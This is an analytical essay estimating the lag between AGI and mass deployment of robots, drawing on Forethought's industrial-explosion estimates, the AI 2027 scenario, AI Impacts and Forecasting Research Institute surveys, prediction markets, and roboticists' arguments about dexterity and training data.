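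Forethought divides the growth into three stages. At first, AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold without any better robots. Robots then gradually take over the physical work, until factories can make robots without people. The machines together must be able to make all the parts, but no single robot needs to copy itself. In the third stage, the machines become very small, because small things are quicker to build. Fruit fly populations can double in days, which Forethought takes as a rough guide to how fast tiny machines might multiply. This last stage matters little for the lag, since tens of millions of robots would probably be at work long before it.

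The speed at the start of the robot stage matters much more. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how long a doubling would take with today's physical technology and plentiful AI labour.

The method Forethought trusts more compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, US manufacturers added value equal to a little under half the value of their physical capital. If all the added value went into more factories and machines, that capital would double in about two years. Forethought reduces this estimate to a year or less because automated factories could run all night and very capable AI might make them two to four times as productive.

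The other method asks how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive as an average worker would do six times as much, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in

$100,000 ÷ $240,000 per year ≈ 5 months.

This estimate is too short, because robot makers would soon have to build new factories, which normally takes one or two years. Forethought therefore lengthens the estimate to between one and two years, then cuts it to about a year or less because AI would do the engineering and management that people now do.

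The main text gives a doubling time "on the order of a year". The appendix ends with "a few years", after pointing out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years. The difference has a large effect on the lag. Forethought says that companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025, and reaching about 50 million from there takes nine doublings. It also expects growth to speed up as robots get cheaper, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. The time to reach 50 million would then be:

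| First doubling takes | Growth rate doubles after 1 doubling | After 3 doublings | After 5 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 years | about 5 years | 7 years |
| 2 years | 4 years | about 10 years | 14 years |

The middle column matches the rate at which costs have fallen in the economy as a whole. These times start when AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies, which may be later than AGI. If learning to do that took a few years, the lag after AGI could be more than five years even with a one-year first doubling, and well over ten with a two-year one. A larger starting stock of a million robots would shorten the middle estimate in the top row only from about five years to about four. Forethought's figures are therefore compatible with both short and long estimates.

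Kokotajlo and Lifland also use a doubling time of about a year, partly because a car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. They estimate that Tesla's factory in Shanghai weighs well under a million tons and makes 1.5 million tons of cars a year. But much of a car's weight comes from steel, batteries and parts that other companies make, and a robot industry that copied itself would have to copy those suppliers too. Forethought's comparison of value and capital handles this better because it counts the whole manufacturing sector.

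### Disputed assumptions

*AI 2027* and *The Industrial Explosion* both assume that AI does plentiful and excellent engineering work, robots attract heavy investment, companies convert existing factories quickly, and governments mostly allow all this. *AI 2027* relies more on AI being far better than human engineers.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, discusses the objections to rapid progress in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Sceptics expect a shortage of computing power to slow AI research, and factory construction and regulation to slow automation. If both objections are right, AI and the economy would improve each other gradually over decades. Alexander replies that smarter researchers would use computing power more efficiently, and that about half of the growth in AI since 2020 has come from better algorithms. Erdil disagrees, since he doubts that AI will rapidly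 improve its own software. If he is right, the world could have AGI for years without the superhuman engineers who bring robots so quickly in *AI 2027*.

Even superhuman engineers would need data from the physical world. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026), gathering this data at scale is slow and expensive. Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, while Google DeepMind's Open X-Embodiment collection has about a million episodes of robots attempting tasks. An episode contains far more information than a token, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but still very large.

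Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that their AI systems would need real-world experiments, but expect them to need far fewer than human engineers would. They also expect the AI to have built excellent simulations, and companies such as Tesla to have produced large fleets of robots by 2027 and collected data from them. The argument about fleets looks weak for their original dates, because companies were making so few humanoids when Cotra and Lee debated in 2026. The argument that AI would need fewer experiments is stronger. People learn to assemble furniture without watching a million demonstrations, so learning this efficiently is possible in principle, but it is unclear whether AI will do so by the time it can do all remote work.

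Investment is probably the easiest assumption to defend. A million robots a month at $100,000 each would cost $1.2 trillion a year, about 4% of the US economy. But a robot maker that invested too early could go bankrupt if demand came a year late, as Amodei fears with computing power. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by early 2028 and pays for car plants with a fraction of a percent of its shares. Half a percent would be worth $50 billion, and a company that pays in shares has no loan to default on. Lee's doubt that firms would want humanoid robots also matters less in this scenario, because most of the early robots build more factories. But investors would have to value the company at $10 trillion long before it had sold many robots.

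The speed of factory conversion is much harder to defend. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* looks at sudden jumps in demand, such as American mobilisation in the Second World War and the need for drones in Ukraine. In the most comparable cases, production grew 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as before. At that rate, robot output would double every 5 to 8 months for four-legged machines and every 10 to 16 months for more established types. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, output goes from 100,000 a month to a projected million within about four months, doubling roughly every five weeks. Epoch AI also reports that a new factory takes more than two years to build in most Western countries, so the extra robots would have to come from existing plants. At one robot for each car, a million robots a month would need every car plant in the US.

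Kokotajlo and Lifland say the industrial conversion in their scenario is about five times faster than the one in the Second World War, though they are very uncertain about this. They imagine nearly a million superintelligences on the phone to workers and suppliers at once, telling each worker which piece to install and tracking every delivery. They also cite a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time, but they don't take it at face value. The comparison is generous, because a data centre is mostly a building full of equipment that other companies have already designed and made.

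The lag stays fairly short even if growth is slower, as long as converted car plants start production at a high rate. Suppose that AGI arrives in July 2027, as in the scenario, and that converted plants make 100,000 robots a month by mid-2028. If output doubled every five months, the total made would reach 20 million in mid-2030, three years after AGI. If it doubled every 16 months, the total would reach 20 million in late 2032, a little over five years after AGI. Starting from 10,000 robots a year instead, the same doubling times would give dates of about 2033 and late 2041, or lags of roughly six and fourteen years. So the claim that most needs support is that car plants could switch to making robots within months. The scenario's figure of 100,000 a month assumes that a robot is roughly as hard to make as a car, and the scenario does not discuss where the motors, gears and hands would come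 from.

Lee bases his objection about regulation on driverless taxis. He says Waymo basically has working technology but will still need years to build enough cars and get enough approvals to replace most human taxi drivers. The zones in *AI 2027* are an answer to this objection, because robots inside them don't need a city council's permission or a household's trust. The other main customer is the military. Tens of millions of robots in the zones would count as mass deployment even if hardly anyone had one at home.

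The answer depends on governments being willing to create the zones, though, and *AI 2027* describes a public that doesn't want them. In the slowdown ending, by March 2028, OpenBrain's net approval rating is about −20%, most voters want AI development to stop, and all the presidential candidates promise to be tough on the company's leaders. The US government waives the rules anyway because it is afraid of losing to China. If it feared China less, or if Congress were stronger, American robot makers would face much the same approvals as Waymo.

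## What expert surveys and prediction platforms imply

Group forecasts average out some of the quirks of individual forecasters. But large surveys usually ask for the dates of separate milestones, so anyone who wants the lag between AGI and mass robot deployment has to subtract one date from another. The result can be anything from a negative number to several decades, depending on which dates they choose.

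### Two questions about nearly the same event

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) is the third of four surveys that the research group has sent to published AI researchers since 2016. About 15% of those it reached replied, 2,778 in all. Some gave dates for high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task, and others for "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions asked about what would be feasible, not what companies would have adopted.

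*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first survey, found a large gap between the two answers. The latest survey also found one, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024, kept 1,580 of the respondents for its analysis and published the results in September 2026. The table shows the date by which each group as a whole gave each event a 50% chance of happening.

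| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

High-level machine intelligence already includes physical tasks, so the 56-year gap doesn't measure how long robots would need to catch up with AI. Going by the definitions, the gap should be close to zero. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they don't know the cause.

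They offer some possible explanations. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about full automation had first given dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking through particular jobs may have made them more cautious. Some may have ignored the instruction about feasibility and given a date for adoption. Others may have thought about physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks.

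The gap would be evidence about robots if that last explanation were the main one, but respondents often had desk jobs in mind when they gave such late dates. Before giving a date for full automation, they named a job they expected to be among the last automated. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77, healthcare with 56, management with 49 and the arts, sport and media with 39. Healthcare involves plenty of physical work, but building and repair were not in the top five. AI researchers may well overrate the difficulty of their own kind of work, but that would not change which jobs led them to give such late dates.

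AI Impacts' method of combining the answers probably widens the gap too. It fits a smooth curve to each person's three pairs of years and probabilities, then averages the curves. If 40% of respondents think the last jobs will take many centuries, and the other 60% expect full automation much sooner, the average reaches 50% only when the 60% are about 83% sure that it has happened. If another tenth of respondents joined the sceptics, the average would reach 50% only when the remaining half were completely sure, which could be many decades later. So a modest difference in opinion about a few jobs that are hard to automate can greatly change the 50% date. The dates for a 10% chance are much closer together, at 2027 and 2037 in the 2023 survey.

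Answers to the same question varied widely with its format. In 2023, half of the people asked about high-level machine intelligence named the years by which they would give it a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the rest gave its probability within 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% date was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. That 17-year difference is longer than most of the lags that forecasters argue about.

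### Laundry, LEGO and house wiring

The same AI Impacts survey has more direct evidence about robots. It asked about 39 specific tasks, with around 250 people answering on each, and a few of the tasks need a robot body. These include folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing shop employee, assembling any LEGO set from its instructions using hardware not designed for the purpose, and beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets with a two-legged robot. Respondents as a group gave each of these three tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, by 2033.

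The surveyed experts expected it to take 17 years before a machine could install the electrical wiring in a new home, given a one-sentence description of the job and the information an electrician would get. That puts wiring in 2040, seven years before their forecast for high-level machine intelligence and 76 years before their forecast for full automation of labour. Old houses with crawl spaces are harder to wire than new ones, but that is unlikely to account for most of the 76 years.

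The respondents also expected AI to be able to wire a house before it could do some purely mental work. They expected it to take 19 years for AI to be able to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper, and 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. Taken literally, this order implies a short wait for capable robots after AGI, or none at all. But it is weak evidence now, because AI has become much better at mathematics since 2023 and the respondents might well reverse the order today.

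Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for laundry and LEGO hardly changed. These physical tasks were not unusual, since the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average. The difference is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT, which came out between the surveys, impressed researchers without changing their minds about robot hands.

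"Feasible" is also a low bar, since it means that one of the best-funded labs could do the task within a year if it chose to. A robot that folded shirts in a laboratory would pass even if it could do nothing else and broke down daily. The task forecasts therefore help estimate when a capable robot might exist, but not how quickly production would grow or robots would come into wide use.

### A robot that builds a model car

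*When will the first general AI system be devised* is a question on Metaculus, a forecasting website where anyone can enter and update a prediction. Its criteria for AGI, unlike most, require a robot. The system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. It must also pass a Turing test in which the judges try hard to unmask it, and show competence across many fields.

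A companion question covers "weakly general AI", which does not require a robot. A single system must pass an easier Turing test, score around the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and pass two other narrow tests.

The gap between the forecast dates for weakly general AI and the first general AI system doesn't measure the lag between AGI and large-scale robot deployment. It starts too early, because weakly general AI is a far less demanding milestone than AI that can do essentially all remote work. It also ends too early, because one successful demonstration with the model car is enough. The system may use whatever arms and motors suit the job, and they needn't be cheap or durable, so the test leaves out most of Lee's concerns.

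The robot requirement may not be what separates the two dates. The first general AI system has to meet every criterion, so its date depends on whichever is met last. If a robot built the model car years before any system passed the harder Turing test, robotics would not explain the gap. The weakly general question also has an awkward rule that the system must have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training. Its date may therefore partly reflect how long it takes somebody to build and test a system that qualifies, which would narrow the gap.

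An early date for the first general AI system would weaken long estimates based on the difficulty of controlling robots, but would have little effect on those based on the need for factories and repairs.

On Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, the market *Will 1M humanoid robots be manufactured before 2033?* at one point stood at 79%. Few people had traded on it, and it counts every humanoid robot ever made, useful or not. Going from one million robots to fifty million would take between five and six doublings. If the millionth robot and AGI both arrived at the end of 2032, doubling every year would bring the total to fifty million in mid-2038, about six years after AGI. Doubling every two years would bring it there in early 2044, about eleven years after AGI. The market's creator also opened one on whether AGI will come before the millionth humanoid robot.

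### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026 it asked them about AGI, which it defined as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. This standard is more demanding than ordinary competence at remote work, but it excludes physical tasks, so the date AI meets it could serve as the start of the lag between AGI and large-scale robot deployment.

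The experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Interpolating between the experts' figures gives a date of around 2057.

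The question also asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which might be some time after it does. This difference led to a correction of one of the institute's earlier reports, recorded in a forum discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the panel. The average expert expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, but the report had presented this as a 23% probability of the scenario itself.

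The institute says that a recent round of questions covered robotics, but its AGI results include no date for robots. We also can't infer much from the superforecasters' past successes about how they would do on such a question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) says that most of them earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The evidence that their skill lasts comes from several years of geopolitical forecasting, not from forecasts several decades ahead.

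Other researchers put AGI much earlier. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article on a Romanian technology site, reports an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, so the middle respondent expected it around 2029 to 2031. The sample is small, and the definition is looser than the institute's. If robots reached mass deployment in 2045, that would be about 15 years after AGI on the Cybernews date, but 5 years before it on the institute's.

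### Why medians can't be subtracted

Comparing forecasts from different groups produces stranger results. AI Impacts' respondents expect machines that can do every task, including physical ones, by 2042, while the institute's experts expect AI that can do non-physical work by 2050. Subtracting one date from the other would imply that machines will be able to do physical work eight years before non-physical work, which hardly anyone believes. The two groups disagree about how fast AI is progressing, and they answered different questions.

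Subtracting medians can mislead even within a single group. It can make a lag look too long, as in the earlier invented case, and it can also hide a long one. Imagine a forecaster who considers three futures equally likely:

| | AGI | Mass deployment | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early AGI | 2030 | 2042 | 12 years |
| Middling AGI | 2040 | 2042 | 2 years |
| Late AGI | 2050 | 2062 | 12 years |
| Median | 2040 | 2042 | 12 years |

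She thinks a lag of 12 years is twice as likely as a lag of two, even though her median dates for AGI and robots are two years apart. Subtracting the medians gives a misleadingly short estimate because they come partly from different scenarios.

Averages don't have this problem. The average lag in the table is just under nine years, exactly the difference between the average dates. But averages are useless when some people answer "never". Grace and colleagues recorded such answers as 100 million years, and a single one would outweigh thousands of ordinary forecasts.

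A better method is to ask about the interval directly. AI Impacts did this for a different question, asking people to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists and then estimate the chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within a given time. The median answers were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. The respondents were fairly sceptical of the sudden leap in ability that brings robots so quickly in *AI 2027*, although the question's starting point already includes machines that can do physical work.

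In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander also estimates an interval directly, but for desk work. He defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten, partly because personal computers took about 20 years to spread through workplaces that needed them. Tens of millions of robots would take over a much smaller share of the economy than half of all knowledge work, so robots could reach mass deployment sooner than his estimate suggests. But his estimate includes no time for building factories, because software doesn't need them.

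## What robots can do now, and whether AGI would close the gap

Surveys and prediction markets give dates for robots but don't explain what limits robots now. Cotra leans towards thinking the limit is their software, which AGI would supply. Lee thinks their bodies are also a limit, and somebody would still have to redesign, build and test those.

### Fourteen tasks and five grades

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, assessed robots on 14 tasks for Epoch AI. They counted only robots that work without human control, which rules out most factory robots, since those follow a script. For each task, they judged the best robot of any shape on its reliability, speed, cost and transfer (how well it handles new objects and places without retraining), then gave the task one of five grades.

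| Grade | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Robots have shown some of the skills, with severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in the lab | Robots can do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled conditions | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
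| Pilot | Robots do it in the real world, in limited areas | Carrying a person through a large building; delivering food |
| Production | Robots do it commercially and it pays | Picking and placing varied items; underwater inspection |

Three of the four tasks in the top two grades mainly involve moving from place to place. A robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it picks up a glass. The fourth task is warehouse picking, where Amazon's robot arm Vulcan handles items ranging from books to bags of sweets. Rivière and Denain interviewed roboticists who put the reliability of such systems above 99%, and possibly at 99.9%. The job suits a robot because the company can design the warehouse around the robot, and Vulcan can call for a person when it can't handle an item.

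Package sorting is less advanced. Figure, a humanoid maker, filmed one of its robots for an uncut hour as it moved packages between conveyor belts and turned them to show their barcodes. It got about 95% right, at about a quarter of human speed. Longer hours and more robots can make up for the slowness. At that speed, a robot running 20 hours a day does five hours of human work, so eight robots could replace five people on eight-hour shifts. The errors are more serious. A 95% success rate means 50 mistakes in every 1,000 packages, compared with one at 99.9%. Errors also build up over a long job. A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a ten-step chore without a mistake only about 60% of the time.

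Rivière and Denain think the main bottleneck is transfer, the ability to apply what a robot has learned to new tasks and settings. Most demonstrations show a robot that its makers trained on one task in one setting. A DYNA Robotics machine folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success and no human help, but napkins are all much alike. Physical Intelligence, which makes robot software, reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Its robot has also folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home that was new to it, which is one of the few good demonstrations of transfer. A factory owner can manage without transfer by keeping everything in the same place, but a building site changes every day, and few people would want to retrain a home robot whenever they bought new saucepans.

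The most promising route to better transfer is the robot foundation model, a large model that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to control robots. The Toyota Research Institute tested one against single-task models in 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones, and it did as well or better on nearly every task. For the hardest tasks, companies still have to train the model further on the specific job.

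Robots do much worse on another measure. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, reports that Stanford's latest AI Index found robots failing about 88% of household tasks. This can be consistent with 95% on T-shirts, because companies choose what to demonstrate, while an average over many chores includes some that nobody has worked on. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) itself describes AI's move into physical spaces as still early. All such scores need some caution. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, tests need either large simulations or real machines that somebody has to reset after each attempt, and some developers have started to game the rankings.

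### A challenge that lasted a few months

In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a "robot Olympics" of fifteen tasks that an eight-year-old can do. In one, the robot must hang up a man's shirt that starts with a sleeve inside out, and in another it must clean peanut butter off its own hand. Holson tried to choose tasks that would force developers to go beyond what robots could already do with only cameras and simple grippers.

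Holson designed a test for humanoid robots, and within months Physical Intelligence had shown robots doing most of its tasks with cameras and simple grippers. He said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had "wildly underestimated" what this equipment could do. He had expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but the company achieved both by adding more training demonstrations.

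The robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average. According to Rivière and Denain, the robot with the key took about five times as long as a person and didn't look at the keyhole while lining up the key, so it had probably learned those particular locks. Nobody showed it opening another one. A robot that could unlock any house would need to be far more capable, but Physical Intelligence collected less than nine hours of data for most of the tasks. Holson, an expert, had tried to think of tasks beyond current robots and was wrong within a year, which is a reason to distrust confident claims that a particular skill is decades away. Holson has since published a harder set of tasks.

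### Why Brooks expects slow progress

Rodney Brooks has built robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and works with Holson at a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do people's manual jobs as well as people do, and more cheaply, within decades. He has a commercial interest in this view, since investors have asked him why he bothers with wheels if humanoids will soon take over, but his argument doesn't depend on that interest.

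Brooks doubts the idea, popular among humanoid companies, that robots can learn to use their hands by watching enough video. Developers taught computers to recognise speech, label images and write text by giving them huge amounts of data, but he argues that people had already worked out how to record each kind of data. Telephone engineers had learned which parts of a sound a listener needs, cameras preserve what a viewer needs, and writing preserves language. Engineers can't yet record what a hand feels, store it and play it back to somebody else.

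The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some kinds detect the faint vibration of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons also sense force. Brooks describes an experiment by the Swedish researcher Roland Johansson, in which a woman took a match out of a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she dropped and fumbled matches and took four times as long.

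The experiment is also evidence that robots could be useful without a full sense of touch. The woman still lit the match with numb fingertips, and robots that are four times slower than people can already be useful. She could feel with the rest of her hand, though, unlike a robot with no touch at all. But Physical Intelligence's robots have turned keys without force sensors, so touch can't be essential for everything that Brooks and Holson thought needed it. It may be essential for reliability, because a robot that can't feel a key catching has few ways to notice what has gone wrong.

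In a comment under his essay, Brooks answers a reader who mentions a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. He agrees that her independence is remarkable, but says her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires. He adds that people without arms can't do factory jobs either, unless somebody restructures the jobs. Brooks is disputing the claim by companies selling humanoids that no restructuring is necessary.

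His other objection is that full-size humanoids aren't safe to walk near people. Today's models stay upright by pumping energy into stiff legs through powerful motors, so a robot that falls may swing its metal legs fast enough to injure somebody. Small humanoids seem safe, but doubling every dimension of a robot multiplies its mass by eight and the energy in its moving limbs by at least as much. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot. He doesn't expect regulators to certify such robots for places they share with people until somebody invents a safer way of walking. A commenter who appears to work for Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, replied that a robot safe enough to work among people in a factory was at most 24 months away. The safety problem is serious for homes and hospitals, but it would delay mass deployment much less if most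 robots worked behind fences or in factories without people.

By Brooks's own rule of thumb, the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away when he wrote in 2025, so it would come after 2035. This is a date for *R*, the first robot worth copying, so the wait after AGI depends on when AGI arrives. It would be at least five years if AGI arrived in 2030 and perhaps zero if it arrived in 2040. Brooks also assumes the AI methods that humanoid companies use today and doesn't consider how much AGI would help.

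He expects plenty of "humanoid" robots around 2040, but thinks people will use the word more loosely by then. He predicts that the robots will have wheels instead of feet, one to three arms, and often simple grippers or suction cups, and that many will do specialised jobs. If some of them could do a wide range of physical work and companies made tens of millions, that would be mass deployment, even though today's humanoid makers would have bet on the wrong design. His forecast is therefore much more pessimistic about that design than about robots in general.

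Brooks has published dated predictions since 2018 and reviews them every January. In 2018 he predicted that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing, before 2028. He thinks his predictions from that year have held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) includes humanoids among his newer predictions, which run until the start of 2036. Brooks points out in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* that these do not cover what might happen afterwards, so they don't show whether he would expect a long lag after AGI in, say, 2032.

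### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes a related argument about the quantity of data. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the material that trains a large AI model. The figure is similar for Llama 3, whose 15 trillion training tokens are about 11 trillion words. Reading them at 240 words a minute, day and night, would take nearly 90,000 years.

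Robots need video of a task paired with the exact movements of every motor. The largest such collection Goldberg knew of held about one year of data. He says that at this rate a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years.

There are three obvious ways to get more data, and he finds problems with each:

- People can steer robots through tasks and record the movements, but eight hours of work produces only eight hours of data.
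- Developers can simulate the tasks. This works well for flying, walking and even backflips. It works badly for manipulation, because an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it.
- Developers can use internet videos, and YouTube alone has about 35,000 years of them. But it is very hard to recover precise finger movements in three dimensions from a flat picture.

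Goldberg prefers a fourth way, in which companies use traditional engineering to make robots good enough for a narrow job, sell them, and collect data while the robots work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, has gathered 22 years of data in four years from its package-sorting machines. The machines still drop a package a few times an hour, and a person steps in. The company has used the data to teach its robots to stack packages as well as sort them.

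The industry could close the 100,000-year gap within 17 years if it collected one year of data in the first year and doubled the amount every year. It could go faster by spending more. One hundred thousand years is about 880 million hours, so at $10 an hour the operators would cost roughly $9 billion, plus the cost of the robots. That is a lot for a robotics company but not for the AI industry as a whole. Varied data may be harder to buy, and 100,000 years of folding the same towel would teach a robot very little. Goldberg also suspects that robots will need more data than language models did, because physical work is more complex.

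AGI could narrow the gap in two ways. It could do the work of the programmers and physicists who write simulators and analyse video, both of which Goldberg describes as grand challenges for researchers. It might also learn physical skills from as little data as people need. But if developers reach AGI by training it on enormous amounts of desk work, it might need just as much data to learn plumbing.

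In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg says that humanoids won't be able to do surgery or work as butlers in two years, five years "or even 10 years". He mainly blames dexterity, and says no robot can pick up a wine glass or change a light bulb. Five months later, Rivière and Denain described a Figure robot moving glasses, bowls and plates between the sink, the dishwasher and the cupboards, though not small cutlery. Part of Goldberg's list is therefore already out of date, but his wider point that robots lack reliable hands still looks right.

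Many of his colleagues agree about humanoids. In Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*, Goldberg discusses a debate at a recent robotics conference in China on whether humanoids would replace most human workers by 2050. About 80% of some 3,000 people in the audience voted no beforehand, and 90% did afterwards. This is weak evidence for a long lag, because fifty million robots would be enough for mass deployment but would replace only a small percentage of the world's workers. Goldberg also attributes the shift in votes mainly to the argument that US unemployment stayed roughly constant through the arrival of cars, computers and mobile phones. Somebody persuaded by this could still expect very capable robots.

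### Roboticists who trust data more

Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake, professors at MIT, are more optimistic about learning from data. They argued for it in a debate that Goldberg moderated at a robotics conference in Atlanta in May 2025. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) describes the debate. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Rus said that equations work well in controlled places but fail in ordinary ones, where a robot needs experience to adapt. Her laboratory asks volunteers to cook while sensors record their joints, gaze and fingertip pressure. This data includes touch, which partly addresses Brooks's objection, although a few sensors are much cruder than skin.

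Tedrake described a two-armed robot with simple grippers that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. His team used to program by hand what a robot should do after a slip. As they added demonstrations of many tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes without that programming. He compared this with language and vision, where more data also made models surprisingly robust. If he is right, robots might improve at manipulation fairly suddenly once there are enough demonstrations, and the simple grippers on today's robots might be good enough for much more than they do now.

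On the other side, Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park argued that robots also need mathematical models of the physical world. Kaelbling worried about systems that work until they suddenly fail, and Billard pointed out that real-world data is scarce and that physical tasks vary endlessly. Both sides accepted that data matters, and Tedrake, a leading advocate of data, agreed that robots will probably need models as well. He also said that solving robotics "may take decades", which is longer than the humanoid companies expect. Like them, he was counting from today rather than from AGI.

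### Moravec's paradox

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives a more general reason to expect manual work to be hard to automate. Erdil draws on the roboticist Hans Moravec, who argued in the 1980s that machines struggle with what people find easy because evolution had spent a very long time improving perception and movement, and very little on abstract thought.

Erdil tries to make this more precise. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, the brain's total over the billion seconds in the first 30 years of life is

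(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶) × 10⁹ = 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations.

Training the largest AI systems already takes more computing than this, and far more data than a person ever sees. Since people still do many things better, the brain must learn some of them with better algorithms. The human genome is much too small to store the strengths of the brain's 100 trillion connections, so evolution can only have shaped the brain's layout and how it learns. These should be best suited to old skills that made a large difference to survival.

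Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Reasoning is too recent, and talking was not much use until other people could talk too. Erdil also suggests identifying skills heavily shaped by evolution by how little people differ in them. The best mathematicians might be ten times as productive as typical ones, while nearly everybody can pick up a cup. He therefore expects AI to do much of scientific reasoning, software engineering and management before it replaces car mechanics, plumbers or surgeons. Teachers and pharmacists also work in person, but he doesn't count them among the hard cases because their work needs less dexterity.

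*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay on the site AI as Normal Technology, disputes nearly all of this. It points out that nobody has tested the paradox properly. A fair test would need a sample of all tasks, including those that are easy for both people and computers, such as noughts and crosses, and those that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. AI researchers ignore both kinds because they are boring or hopeless. The remaining tasks are easy for people and hard for AI, or the reverse, so the pattern researchers see comes partly from their own selection.

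The essay also questions whether reasoning is easy for AI. Early programs reasoned well in closed worlds such as chess but failed in open-ended ones, where reasoning needs common sense built on much older abilities. Computer vision, once cited as a case of Moravec's paradox, became another counterexample when AI suddenly got much better at recognising objects around 2012. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas in the 1980s but had to wait for suitable chips. The same thing could happen in robotics tomorrow, so the essay calls the paradox a false comfort for people who work with their hands.

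The selection problem is a good objection to the slogan that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI, but a weaker one to Erdil's claim, which compares jobs that employers already pay people to do. The order he predicts has looked right since 2024, because AI has improved much faster at software than at manipulation. But Goldberg's data gap predicts the same order without appealing to evolution, since programmers have put vast amounts of code online and plumbers have recorded almost nothing useful to a robot. The cause affects how long robots would lag behind AGI. If the problem is mainly a lack of data, spending could solve much of it before AGI, but if it is a poor learning algorithm, progress might have to wait for a new idea, which AGI might find quickly.

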